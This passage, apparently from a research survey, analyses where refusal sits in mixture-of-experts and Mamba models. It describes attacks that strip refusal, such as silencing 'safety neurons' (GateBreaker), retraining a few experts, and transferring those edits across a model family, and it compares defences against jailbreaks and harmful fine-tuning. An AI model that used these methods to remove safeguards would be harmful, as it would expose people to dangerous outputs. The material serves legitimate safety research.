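The second probe uses harmless requests for coding and for translation between Cherokee and English, with and without an instruction that makes the model refuse. Adding the instruction produced a divergence of 0.0098 for coding and 0.0346 for translation, measured on the tokens of the original request. The overlaps were 7.04 and 7.68, respectively. Comparing coding with translation, with the instruction included in both, gave a divergence of 0.3379 and an overlap of 2.93.

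*RARE* adds comparisons without the instruction. Coding and translation diverged by 0.4149, coding and harmful requests by 0.5217, and translation and harmful requests by 0.7072. These large values are weak evidence about refusal because code and Cherokee sentences differ from most other text in vocabulary and form, so almost any other change would look small in comparison. Refusing because of an instruction may also work differently from refusing for safety, as the dense-model results suggest.

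The third probe comes closest to isolating the effect of harmfulness. It compares harmful prompts with harmless rewrites meant to keep the same topic and sentence structure. The average divergence was 0.1006 for these matched pairs, compared with 0.2362 for random pairs of harmful prompts and 0.2282 for random pairs of harmless ones.

*RASET* lists only seven matched pairs, and some of them change the topic as well as the intent. For example, one replaces deceiving an employer with getting a good job. Some of the 0.1006 divergence therefore probably comes from topic. Still, 0.1006 is more than 40% of the divergence between random prompts. A useful control would be pairs of harmless prompts with equally small changes of wording. If they also diverged by about 0.10, harm would add little to the routing difference, but if they diverged by only 0.03, harm might account for most of it.

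### Whether a small difference could still matter

Zhang and colleagues concede in *RARE* that their results do not exclude experts associated with particular behaviours. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an overlap of 7.18 means that 0.82 of the top eight experts changed per layer on average, or about 39 over 48 layers, which could include quite a few such experts. SAFEx weakened refusal in a version of the same model by disabling only 12. In GPT-OSS, only about two experts changed over 24 layers, so there are far fewer candidates.

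*RouteHijack* (2026) reports differences between experts that an average can hide. In a small DeepSeek MoE model, most experts were about equally active in refusals and in harmful answers to the same requests, but for a distinct subset, activation frequency differed by more than 15 percentage points. As with SteerMoE's scores, the wording of the replies may explain these differences.

Te Lintelo and colleagues used matched prompts that differ in only a few words. A model that reads from left to right must route every token before the first changed word identically in both prompts. If a later routing change triggered refusal, pooling it with those earlier tokens would make it look minor.

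A single expert can have a large effect on output other than refusals. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model with more than a thousand experts in a layer. Blocking one of them lowered the probability of time-related output by 33.7%, and blocking another lowered that of geographic output by 23.2%, while blocking random experts had no effect. Blocking two other chosen experts had almost no effect, probably because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. A small routing change can therefore alter a model's output, but there is no direct evidence that such a change normally causes refusal.

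RARE's steering method suppressed refusal while the router's scores stayed almost constant, so suppressing refusal also does not require a change of route. This is a reason to examine what happens inside the experts.

### Silencing neurons inside the experts

Each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons. A neuron here is one intermediate value, which the expert computes from the token's vector and uses to scale a fixed output vector. For expert $e$ with neurons $n = 1, \dots, N$,

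$$E_e(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(x)\,w_n$$

where $a_n(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $w_n$ is the vector it adds to the output. Setting $a_n(x)$ to zero removes that neuron's contribution without disabling the rest of the expert.

Lichao Wu, Sasha Behrouzi and colleagues used this kind of intervention in *GateBreaker*, presented at USENIX Security 2026. They first chose the experts that the router selected most often on harmful prompts. They then searched those experts and any shared experts for "safety neurons", whose activations were unusually high on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones, and set those neurons to zero while the model ran.

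When the researchers silenced an average of 2.6% of the neurons in each targeted layer (at most 2.9%), average attack success on the StrongREJECT benchmark rose from 7.4% to 64.9% across eight models. Silencing only those in the first half of the layers raised it to 40.8%, so neurons in the second half evidently matter too.

Random controls make this better evidence than SAFEx's expert masking. Silencing the same number of random neurons gave an average of 7.8% when they were drawn from all experts and 11.8% when they were drawn only from the selected experts. General damage to those experts therefore explains little of the effect, although the second control reached 28.4% in Hunyuan-A13B. The random neurons were probably less active on harmful prompts than the safety neurons, so a stricter control would match the two groups for activity.

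Attack success rose gradually as the safety neurons' activations were reduced, from 22.4% at a 35% reduction to 45.0% at a 65% reduction. The researchers take this as evidence that many neurons contribute to refusal together. That is plausible, but an average over hundreds of requests can rise smoothly even if each request has a sharp threshold at which refusal fails.

They also compared two ways of choosing which neurons to silence within the experts. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two values, one from the "gate projection" (unrelated to the router) and one from the "up projection". Silencing neurons chosen by their gate values gave an attack success rate of 55.9%, compared with 20.6% for those chosen by their up values. In most of these models, setting either value to zero makes the product zero, so the difference suggests that gate values are better at identifying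 the relevant neurons. It does not show that refusal is located in the gate projection.

Two safety classifiers and a human check screened the replies, but nobody graded the replies' usefulness, so the 64.9% would probably be lower with stricter grading. As a side effect, average accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 59.4% to 52.8%, and in Phi-3.5-MoE from 63.9% to 43.1%.

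### Routed and shared experts

Four of the eight models have shared experts. The researchers silenced safety neurons in the routed experts alone, in the shared experts alone, and in both. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Unmodified | Routed experts only | Shared experts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5.1 | 13.1 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 22.0 | 48.6 | 14.1 | 53.6 |
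| Hunyuan-A13B | 10.9 | 68.4 | 39.9 | 76.9 |
| OpenPangu-Pro-MoE-72B | 6.1 | 24.9 | 50.2 | 73.1 |
| Average | 11.0 | 38.8 | 36.6 | 65.3 |

In Qwen1.5-MoE and OpenPangu, silencing neurons in the shared experts weakened refusal much more than silencing neurons in the routed experts. This is the clearest evidence against the view that refusal lies only in the routing, because the router cannot send a harmful request towards shared experts or away from them.

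The pattern does not hold in every model. In DeepSeek-MoE, silencing the shared experts' neurons lowered attack success to 14.1%, from 22.0% in the unmodified model, and nearly all of the effect of silencing neurons in both shared and routed experts came from the routed ones. Hunyuan seems to depend on both, but more on the routed experts. Four models are too few to tell whether architecture or training explains the difference.

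### Transfer within a model family

The researchers also identified safety neurons in one model, then silenced the neurons in the same positions in related models without any new analysis. Across eight tests, average attack success rose from about 17% to 68%. In a marketing version of GPT-OSS-20B it rose from 0% to 84.0%, but in a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B it rose only from 6.1% to 32.3%. A coding version of Qwen1.5-MoE already answered 88.9% of harmful requests, so its rise to 91.2% is little evidence for or against transfer.

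Transfer suggests that these neurons usually keep much the same function after further training. Zhou and colleagues found similar stability in neurons generally. They ranked neurons by their contribution to an expert's output and compared the rankings across successive checkpoints from three open model families. The median correlation was 0.842 to 0.939 during pretraining and 0.997 to 0.998 during later training. A neuron that responds to a dangerous topic would therefore probably transfer as well as one that produces refusal, so transfer cannot be used to distinguish them.

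### Retraining a few experts

Zhang and colleagues used RASET to remove refusals by fine-tuning five to eight experts per model and freezing the router and all other parts. The trained weights made up 0.12% to 0.95% of each model's parameters. Average attack success over five models was 78.6% by the raw measure, 74.0% counting only valid replies, and 50.5% counting only high-quality replies. SteerMoE scored 12.9% on this last measure, the strictest of the three.

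The researchers attribute the better answers to keeping each request with the experts suited to its topic. This may be partly right, but the training also rewarded compliant openings and good answers to harmless prompts. Forcing experts on or off involves no such training, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of routing.

Freezing the router did not keep the routes fixed, because the retrained experts changed the residual stream, which later routers take as input. The overlap between the original and retrained models' routing was 5.66 out of 8 on harmful prompts, compared with 7.03 on coding and 7.10 on translation. The researchers describe the routing on harmful prompts as largely preserved. But when the first probe compared different harmful prompts, it found similar overlaps of 5.34 for GPT-OSS and 5.79 for DeepSeek, and the researchers treated those differences in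 routing as substantial. The routing changed most on the prompts where refusal disappeared, and this change could be a cause of the lost refusal or a side effect.

Fine-tuning also tests something different from silencing. It shows that changing certain experts is enough to make the model comply, but those changes might override a refusal signal from elsewhere.

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training the experts whose removal most disrupted refusal led to only 20.5% attack success on the strictest measure, while training those with the most routing weight on harmful prompts led to 58.5%. The best experts to train for compliance may simply be those that process the most harmful text, whether or not refusal normally depends on them.

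### Topic experts or refusal experts

GateBreaker and RASET both choose routed experts by how much the router uses them on harmful prompts. If routing mainly follows content, this will select experts that process text about weapons, drugs or hacking, along with experts that the router uses heavily on almost all prompts.

GateBreaker's first step does not compare harmful prompts with harmless ones. When the researchers checked one middle layer in each of two models, the experts used most on harmful prompts were also used heavily on harmless ones. Disabling experts starting with the most used quickly raised attack success, while starting with the least used had little effect. This difference does not show a link with safety, because disabling a rarely used expert should have little effect on anything.

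RASET scores each expert by its average weight on harmful prompts minus only part of its average weight on harmless ones, so a general-purpose expert can outrank one used only on harmful prompts. If it subtracted half, for example, an expert with an average weight of 0.20 on both kinds of prompt would score 0.10, while one with 0.08 on harmful prompts and zero on harmless ones would score 0.08. The subtraction raised attack success on DeepSeek-V2-Lite by only 3 points, from 58.5% to 61.5%. Training random experts instead gave a success rate of 8.2%, but those experts probably processed much less harmful text.

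Choosing individual neurons does not remove the problem, because GateBreaker's harmless prompts were general knowledge questions that did not match the harmful ones in topic. A neuron that responds to explosives would look like a safety neuron even if it also responded to a question about mining. Zhou and colleagues show that such topic neurons are common. In each of six models, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons for subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code. Different samples of text on the same subject shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for different subjects. Many of the neurons were in experts that served several subjects.

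If GateBreaker mostly silenced topic neurons, the model might stop refusing because it no longer detected the dangerous subject. It should then also do worse on harmless questions about the subject, such as how mining engineers store explosives safely. The published accuracy tests cover grammar, common sense and school science, so they would probably miss this.

Calling an expert a "topic expert" is a simplification. For each expert, *RouterInterp* looked at the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. These fell into an average of 11.3 unrelated groups in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE. A single coherent topic would give one group, and random assignment would give about 16.6. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes late-layer experts that perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in mathematical formatting, whatever the subject. An expert might therefore respond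 to signs of harm, or to the wording of refusals, alongside a dozen unrelated things, and its overall activity would then barely differ between harmful and harmless text.

### Mixed accounts and how to separate them

Shared experts rule out the view that refusal in these models comes entirely from specialised experts that only harmful requests reach. At least two mixed accounts still fit all the results.

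One possibility is that routing follows content throughout, and many experts contain neurons that contribute to refusal. Some experts contain more of these neurons than others, so forcing a different route can weaken refusal even though the router never responds to harmfulness itself.

In the other possible mechanism, earlier layers detect harm and write a signal to the residual stream. The signal activates refusal neurons in experts that the router would have selected anyway, and it also shifts a few later selections towards experts that strengthen the refusal. Average routing would change little, as in the probes, but those few shifts would still contribute to refusal.

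Swapping routes between matched prompts would help to separate these accounts. Researchers could take a harmful prompt and a harmless version with the same number of tokens, record the experts and routing weights used for the harmless one, and impose them on the harmful one token by token. The routing differences between the two prompts would be necessary for refusal if the model then complied with a coherent answer, but not if it still refused. The reverse swap would test whether routes from a harmful prompt can make the model refuse a harmless one. Because any borrowed route might disrupt the model, both tests would need a control using routes from a third prompt that differs from the tested prompt just as much in wording but not in harm.

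A second experiment would silence the neurons that GateBreaker targets while keeping the original routes in every later layer. Silencing neurons in one layer changes the input to later routers, so some of the published effect may come from rerouting. If attack success stayed near 64.9%, the effect would come from inside the experts. A large drop would mean the neurons influence refusal partly through rerouting.

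## Training mixture-of-experts models so that refusal does not rest on a few experts

If refusal in an MoE model depends on a few experts, as Lai and colleagues argue, developers can either keep harmful requests on the routes where the model learned to refuse or teach more of the network to refuse, so that the route matters less. Of four recent methods, SafeMoE takes the first approach, MESA and SEAL mainly take the second, and RASA combines them. The results are good evidence that many different experts can learn to refuse, but weaker evidence that preserving the routes is what preserves refusal.

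### How later fine-tuning changes routing

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Earlier research, mostly on dense models, found that a few harmful examples in that data can undo refusal, and that even harmless data can weaken it.

In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) trained three MoE models on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples, and separately on 5,500 ordinary instructions. During training, they recorded the router's weights at the last token of harmful requests. With both datasets, the weights drifted from the original model's and the share of unsafe replies rose. Both changes were larger when the data included harmful examples.

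Routing drift and unsafe replies correlated strongly, but both increase as training proceeds, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. In most experiments, Kim and colleagues trained only small adapters on the attention layers. The routers' weights stayed the same, so all the drift came from changes in their input vectors. If fine-tuning weakened a refusal signal in the residual stream, routing could drift as a side effect.

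### SafeMoE's routing penalty

SafeMoE, Kim and colleagues' defence, adds a penalty for this drift to the customer's fine-tuning. Let $p$ be the original model's router weights for a harmful request at one layer, and $q$ the weights of the model in training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two lists are identical, and it gives the most weight to the experts that the original model favoured. Suppose a layer has two experts whose selection probabilities move from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5). Then

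$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$$

Training to reduce this number pushes the first expert's probability back towards 0.8. SafeMoE can also divide the router scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the original pair becomes (0.94, 0.06), the new pair stays at (0.5, 0.5), and the penalty rises to 0.47. A low temperature therefore increases the weight of the top-ranked experts in the penalty.

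Kim and colleagues average the penalty over all layers and 100 harmful requests, using only the last token of each request. By default they apply it once per pass through the customer's data, which adds about 2% to the training time. The penalty can adjust any parameter that the fine-tuning trains.

After ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed summaries, OLMoE gave unsafe replies to 62% of JailbreakBench requests, up from zero. With SafeMoE, it gave unsafe replies to 5%, and its summarisation score was 48.9 instead of 49.3. The best of four existing defences reduced unsafe replies only to 13%. SafeMoE's worst result was 17%, on the task of writing database queries. In five larger models, fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples alone led to 67% to 84% unsafe replies, which SafeMoE reduced to between 2% and 8%. The tests measured performance on the customer's task and on general knowledge, but not over-refusal.

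### What a routing penalty preserves

If routing mostly follows a request's topic, as the controlled routing probes suggest, then preserving routing keeps sending requests about weapons to the experts that process text about weapons. That alone would not preserve refusal, because fine-tuning could change what those experts do. Yet SafeMoE works well even when fine-tuning updates every parameter, reducing unsafe replies from OLMoE from 58% to 2% in that test.

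Perhaps a few routing choices depend on whether the prompt is harmful, and the penalty preserves those along with the rest. The last token is a sensible place to look for them, since te Lintelo, Wu and Picek found that routing differs most between harmful and harmless prompts at the last few tokens.

The penalty may instead protect refusal by preserving information in the residual stream. To keep the router weights unchanged at every layer, training has to preserve the part of the stream that the routers can detect. If that part includes evidence of harm, the experts and later attention layers will continue to receive that evidence. SafeMoE would then protect refusal even if the choice of expert made no difference.

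Forcing the original routes on a model fine-tuned without the penalty would help separate these explanations. If this restored refusal, it would show that the change in routes had caused much of the loss. Kim and colleagues do not report this experiment, but the RASA paper reports a similar one on models trained to be safer.

### RASA and the routing shortcut

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suspected that safety training might teach the router to send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse, instead of changing the experts that had answered them. To check, they fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse jailbreaks, then made the trained model process each prompt using the original model's routes. They ran the same test on a model trained with their own method, RASA. The table gives the percentage of replies that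 a judge rated harmless.

| Type of jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning, own routes | Full fine-tuning, original routes | RASA, own routes | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Nested stories | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasive wording | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

This is the best evidence so far that routing can contribute to refusal, at least after this kind of training, but it probably exaggerates the contribution. Full fine-tuning had changed the routing five to nine times as much as RASA had, so restoring the original routes disturbed the fully fine-tuned model much more than the RASA-trained one. A useful control would have been to substitute routes that differed just as much but came from another source.

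The fully fine-tuned models also handled harmless requests poorly. After training on a single type of jailbreak, OLMoE refused 72% to 100% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. In one case, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62% to about 1%. Safety training that mixes in ordinary tasks might depend less on rerouting.

RASA starts from pairs of prompts. Each pair has a plainly worded harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. For each expert, Liang and colleagues compute

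$$\Delta_e = f_e(\text{jailbreak}) - f_e(\text{plain})$$

where $f_e$ is how often the router selects the expert, and they choose the 10% to 15% of experts with the highest values. They call these "safety-critical", but the experts in question become more active when refusal fails, which is roughly the opposite of SAFEx's control experts. Training then alternates between two steps. The first freezes the router and trains the chosen experts to refuse the jailbreaks. The second freezes the experts and trains the router, using a Kullback–Leibler penalty to make its average choices on jailbreaks match those on the plain requests.

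After training on all three types of jailbreak, OLMoE gave harmless replies to at least 98% of each type. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 100%, from a starting range of 4–9%. Training on only one type gave much less protection against the others. For example, OLMoE trained on altered characters gave harmless replies to only 18% of jailbreaks using nested stories and 20% of those using persuasive wording. General ability held up, but refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3.

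Most of the effect seems to come from training the experts rather than the router. When Liang and colleagues left out the router step, OLMoE still scored 100% on altered characters and 90% on nested stories after training on each. When they trained only the router, it scored 18% and 8%.

It is less clear that RASA has to train those particular experts. Resetting them to their original weights cut the share of harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while resetting an equal number of random experts cut it only to 92%. But RASA had never trained most of the random experts, so resetting them changed little. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues trained random experts instead. These models matched RASA on the jailbreak used in training and did much better on the other jailbreaks, but their over-refusal was 22 to 72 points higher. Many experts can therefore learn to refuse, and RASA's selection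 mainly helps the model avoid refusing harmless requests.

The choice of experts may partly reflect the form of the jailbreaks. In OLMoE, 86% to 96% of the experts chosen during training were in the first four of 16 layers, where routing probably depends more on unusual characters or phrasing than on intent. SafeMoE's penalty, by contrast, worked about as well when applied only to the upper half of OLMoE as when applied to the whole model.

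### MESA: spreading safety training over more experts

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, choose experts by how cheaply they can take on safety training. They rank experts by how often the router selects them on a mix of harmful and ordinary prompts. In their experiments, the busiest experts had little left to gain from safety training, while retraining rarely used ones damaged the model's other abilities. They therefore assign each expert the cost

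$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f + \alpha)(100 - f)^2}$$

where $f$ is its percentile in the ranking, with 0 for the busiest. With $\alpha = 10$, the setting for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the cost is lowest near the 27th percentile. It is about twice as high for the busiest expert and 20 times as high at the 90th percentile. Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that rarely used experts are fragile, but it assumes that an expert's sensitivity to changes rises faster than its use falls.

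MESA then uses optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest way to redistribute something. If $P_i$ is expert $i$'s current share of the routing and $\pi_i$ its new share, the method minimises

$$\sum_i \pi_i C_i + \varepsilon\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, P)$$

The first term favours low-cost experts, and the second keeps the new shares close to the old ones. Leaving aside some further constraints on the totals, the solution is $\pi_i \propto P_i\, e^{-C_i/\varepsilon}$, so an expert that the router almost never selects stays that way even if its cost is low. MESA trains the router and the experts with the largest $\pi_i$. A routing loss steers tokens towards the lower-cost experts on harmful prompts and holds the router to its original choices on ordinary ones.

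Sun and colleagues trained different parts of two models separately. The table shows the percentage of safe replies on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Parts trained | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, safe replies | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | Qwen3-30B-A3B, safe replies | Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 56.0 | 75.3 | 96.7 |
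| Router | 60.2 | 52.9 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| All experts | 83.0 | 8.3 | 88.5 | 31.2 |
| Selected experts | 76.2 | 51.5 | 92.1 | 36.7 |
| Selected experts and router | 83.1 | 61.0 | 92.4 | 49.2 |
| The same, with the routing loss (MESA) | 90.9 | 66.1 | 97.7 | 96.4 |

As with RASA, training the experts improved safety more than training the router did. The routing loss improved safety further, but in Qwen3 its main benefit was preserving ability. Without it, accuracy in mathematics fell by almost half.

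The exact choice of experts mattered less for safety. Before adding the routing loss, Sun and colleagues tried taking experts from the middle of the ranking. With these experts, DeepSeek gave safe replies 79.2% of the time and Qwen3 92.0%, close to the 83.1% and 92.4% with optimal transport. Qwen3 reached 92.1% even with the experts that had the highest costs.

MESA lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 75.6% to 69.4% on one coding test and from 54.0% to 49.5% on advanced science questions. The ability benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge, so they would not reveal over-refusal. MESA was also less effective against PAIR, the attack in which a second model keeps revising the prompt. It raised DeepSeek's share of safe replies from 52.1% to 73.5%, slightly below the 75.1% from ordinary fine-tuning.

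Sun and colleagues tested whether refusal had become less concentrated by disabling the five or ten experts most active on harmful prompts. The model trained with MESA usually stayed safer than both the original model and one trained with SAFEx's method. The test is fair only if the experts were ranked by their activity in the retrained model, because MESA is designed to shift work away from the experts that were most active before retraining.

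### SEAL: training the shared experts

Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, avoid the problem of routing by training only the shared experts, which process every token. They attach small adapters to these experts and train the adapters on 41,251 pairs of replies to raise the probability of the safe reply relative to the unsafe one. The adapters increase the parameter count by at most 0.25%, and the router and routed experts stay frozen.

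The table shows attack success rates in percent, before and after SEAL. In the last two columns, the attacker silenced neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, much as in GateBreaker, and then sent plain harmful requests.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Neurons silenced in shared experts | Neurons silenced in routed experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
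| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 32.4 → 19.7 | 39.4 → 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 60.3 → 21.1 | 74.2 → 13.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 14.3 → 2.9 | 48.0 → 25.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 5.7 → 1.1 | 5.9 → 13.2 |

SEAL worked much better on plain requests than on jailbreaks. Average scores on five ability tests fell by less than one point in every model, but Meng and colleagues did not test over-refusal. A variant, SEAL++, which discourages changes to the neurons that already respond to harm, performed similarly in most tests.

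The shared experts did not need to be important for refusal beforehand. When GateBreaker silenced safety neurons in DeepSeek-MoE's shared experts, the model did not refuse any less, yet SEAL improved that model the most on plain requests.

SEAL failed to protect Qwen3.5 when neurons in its routed experts were silenced, and the model answered more harmful requests with the defense than without it. Adding jailbreaks widened the gap, with the original model answering 38.2% of requests and the SEAL version 49.1%. Each shared expert in Qwen3.5 has only 512 neurons, compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE. Meng and colleagues suggest that most of Qwen3.5's refusal lies in the routed experts, and that training the shared ones may have disturbed it.

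Training both routed and shared experts can work better than training either kind alone. In Qwen1.5-MoE, plain requests succeeded 22.2% of the time after training three routed experts, 13.1% after training the shared experts with SEAL++, and 8.2% after training both. When neurons were silenced in both kinds of expert, requests succeeded 4.8% of the time against the model with both trained. The abstract of *SEAL* attributes the 4.8% figure to combining SEAL with a router-level defence, but it comes from this experiment, and Meng and colleagues leave tests with router defences to future work.

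SEAL trains shared experts, so it cannot work on Mixtral, OLMoE, GPT-OSS or Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have none. A developer could add a shared expert and retrain the model, or apply similar training to the attention layers, which also process every token. *SEAL* tests neither option.

### Whether shared experts become a single point of failure

Putting refusal into a few shared experts gives an attacker an obvious target, though these experts have resisted attack fairly well so far. Silencing neurons in SEAL's shared experts raised attack success on plain requests from 8.5% to 21.1% in DeepSeek-MoE and by about four percentage points or less in the other three models. All four defended models still refused more than their undefended versions did under the same attack.

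That attack removes only neurons that stand out on harmful prompts, and SEAL may have taught the model to refuse using other neurons. Meng and colleagues did not completely disable the shared experts or fine-tune only those experts. Disabling them would probably damage the model's general abilities, since they hold knowledge the model uses for every token, but fine-tuning them might not.

### Attackers who know the defence

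RASA has faced the hardest test, an attack Liang and colleagues designed that searches for text to add to a prompt so that the model complies and avoids the retrained experts. The attack succeeded 85% of the time against the original OLMoE, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA, but this was one attack on one small model. In a separate test, AI agents adapted their attack over several turns of conversation, and a model trained with RASA gave harmless replies only 20% of the time. A version trained on conversations did so 45% to 55% of the time.

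SEAL was tested against an attacker with partial knowledge, who knew that the shared experts were defended and so silenced neurons only in the routed experts. Meng and colleagues did not test an attacker who exploited the details of the training.

Sun and colleagues tested MESA only against existing attacks, including Jiang and colleagues' thorough search for unsafe routes. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, that search never succeeded against either MESA or ordinary fine-tuning, so the result does not show that spreading safety over more experts helped. The search as Sun and colleagues ran it may also have been weaker than the original. It succeeded only 22.7% of the time after a form of reinforcement learning that had barely improved the model's resistance to jailbreaks, whereas Jiang and colleagues had reported 94% on the same model without that training.

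Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, but did not test a customer who knew about SafeMoE's penalty. Such a customer might look for examples that change the experts' outputs without changing the routes. This could work, since RASET removed refusals by retraining a few experts with the router frozen, although the routes still shifted somewhat.

SafeMoE also requires the company to run the fine-tuning. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train without the penalty, so for open models the defence has to be in the weights already. Of the other three methods, only SEAL has been tested against such fine-tuning, and 300 harmful examples were enough to raise attack success to at least 47% in every model.

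## Where refusal is read and controlled in a Mamba model

At least some Mamba models have a refusal direction, even though they have no experts to switch off and no attention to carry evidence of harm forward. Removing it from Falcon-Mamba-7B made the model answer about four times as many harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse. The direction worked best when researchers computed it from each layer's new output, before that output joined the residual stream. They could also detect harm from the size of the recurrent update, but that size does not seem to control refusal. Nearly all the evidence comes from one paper, by Bosco and Srinivasan, and its steering results hold only for short replies.

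### The selective scan

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced the selective scan, which does the work that attention does in a transformer. Each layer splits its input into many channels, and each channel keeps a small state of its own. For a single channel whose state is one number $h$, the layer computes

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \frac{e^{\Delta_t A} - 1}{A}\,B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

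Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$ and $y_t$ is the output. The learned parameters $A$ and $D$ stay fixed after training. The model computes the step size $\Delta_t$, the input weight $B_t$ and the readout weight $C_t$ for each token, which is why the scan is called "selective". The last term, $D x_t$, carries the current input to the output directly, bypassing the state.

The step size controls how much the model forgets. With $A = -1$ and $B_t = 1$, the update becomes

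$$h_t = e^{-\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1} + \big(1 - e^{-\Delta_t}\big)\,x_t$$

A step of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state and gives the new input a weight of about 10%, while a step of 2 keeps about 14% and gives the new input about 86%. If the old state is 1 and the new input is 5, the new state is about 1.4 after the small step and 4.5 after the large one. Bosco and Srinivasan write the input's weight as $\Delta_t B_t$, which is a close approximation only for small steps.

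These losses compound. Suppose 20 tokens follow the word that makes a request harmful. If each takes a step of 0.1, about 14% of that word's contribution to the state is left when the reply begins; with steps of 0.01, about 82% is left. Gu and Dao start training with typical steps between 0.001 and 0.1. With steps of 0.001, about 37% would remain after 1,000 tokens, but a single very large step would erase almost everything before it.

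A Mamba layer also has a short convolution that mixes nearby tokens, but it has no separate feed-forward network. The layer therefore adds only its block output to the residual stream, which makes that output the write site.

### Earlier steering of recurrent models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried steering two models that have no attention, Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B. They fine-tuned both on a chat dataset and tested them with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal. To get a steering vector for each behaviour, they averaged the residual stream at answer letters that matched the behaviour and subtracted the average at letters that did not.

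Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size with the same pretraining data. Steering had little or no effect on refusal at this scale. It also affected refusal less in RWKV than in Llama 2 7B. This is weak evidence against a refusal direction in recurrent models, because choosing an answer letter differs from declining a request, and models fine-tuned on general chat may have learned little refusal.

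Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state directly, with a vector computed from the states in the same way, and this changed behaviour in both models. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. They suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state, so steering the state as well would be partly redundant.

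A change to the state can also last beyond the token where it is made. In one example, researchers made a vector from two instructions, one to use French and one to write in English, and added it to RWKV's state once, at the last token before the reply. The model then wrote its whole story about dogs in French. Residual-stream steering usually repeats the addition at every token.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (February 2026), Mohan, Gupta and colleagues multiplied activations instead of adding a direction. They picked out activations that varied strongly with the step size and scaled most of them by 2 or 5. Scores rose by 8.27% on average across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, none of which measured refusal. In the smallest Mamba model, 668 of 768 groups of activations counted as sensitive to the step size, and the researchers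 scaled 590 of them. The result suggests that these activations affect general ability, but it is not evidence that they control refusal in particular.

### Reading harm inside the scan

Falcon-Mamba-7B is a better test case because its instruction-tuned version refuses most plain harmful requests. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) trained the base model, which has no attention layers, on 5.8 trillion tokens. They reported in *Falcon Mamba* that it outperformed Llama 3.1 8B on a public leaderboard.

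Bosco and Srinivasan trained linear probes on different parts of the Mamba model's scan to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. For the test, they wrote both kinds of prompt from the same templates, with phrases of matching length, so that surface wording would be of little help. A probe that used only surface wording had an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing. The probe on the step size scored 0.95, compared with 0.79 for the input weight $B$, 0.78 for the readout weight $C$, and 0.99 for the block output. The step size, which controls how much the model updates its memory, therefore depends partly on whether a request is harmful, or on something closely related.

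This signal does not require refusal training. In five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, the step size gave AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99. In Codestral-Mamba, a coding model that uses the later Mamba-2 design, a probe on the block output separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, even though the model rarely refused anything. When Bosco and Srinivasan added the harmful-minus-harmless direction, the replies stayed the same at low strengths and broke down at high ones, with no refusals in between. The model represented harmfulness but had learned little refusal behaviour for the direction to trigger.

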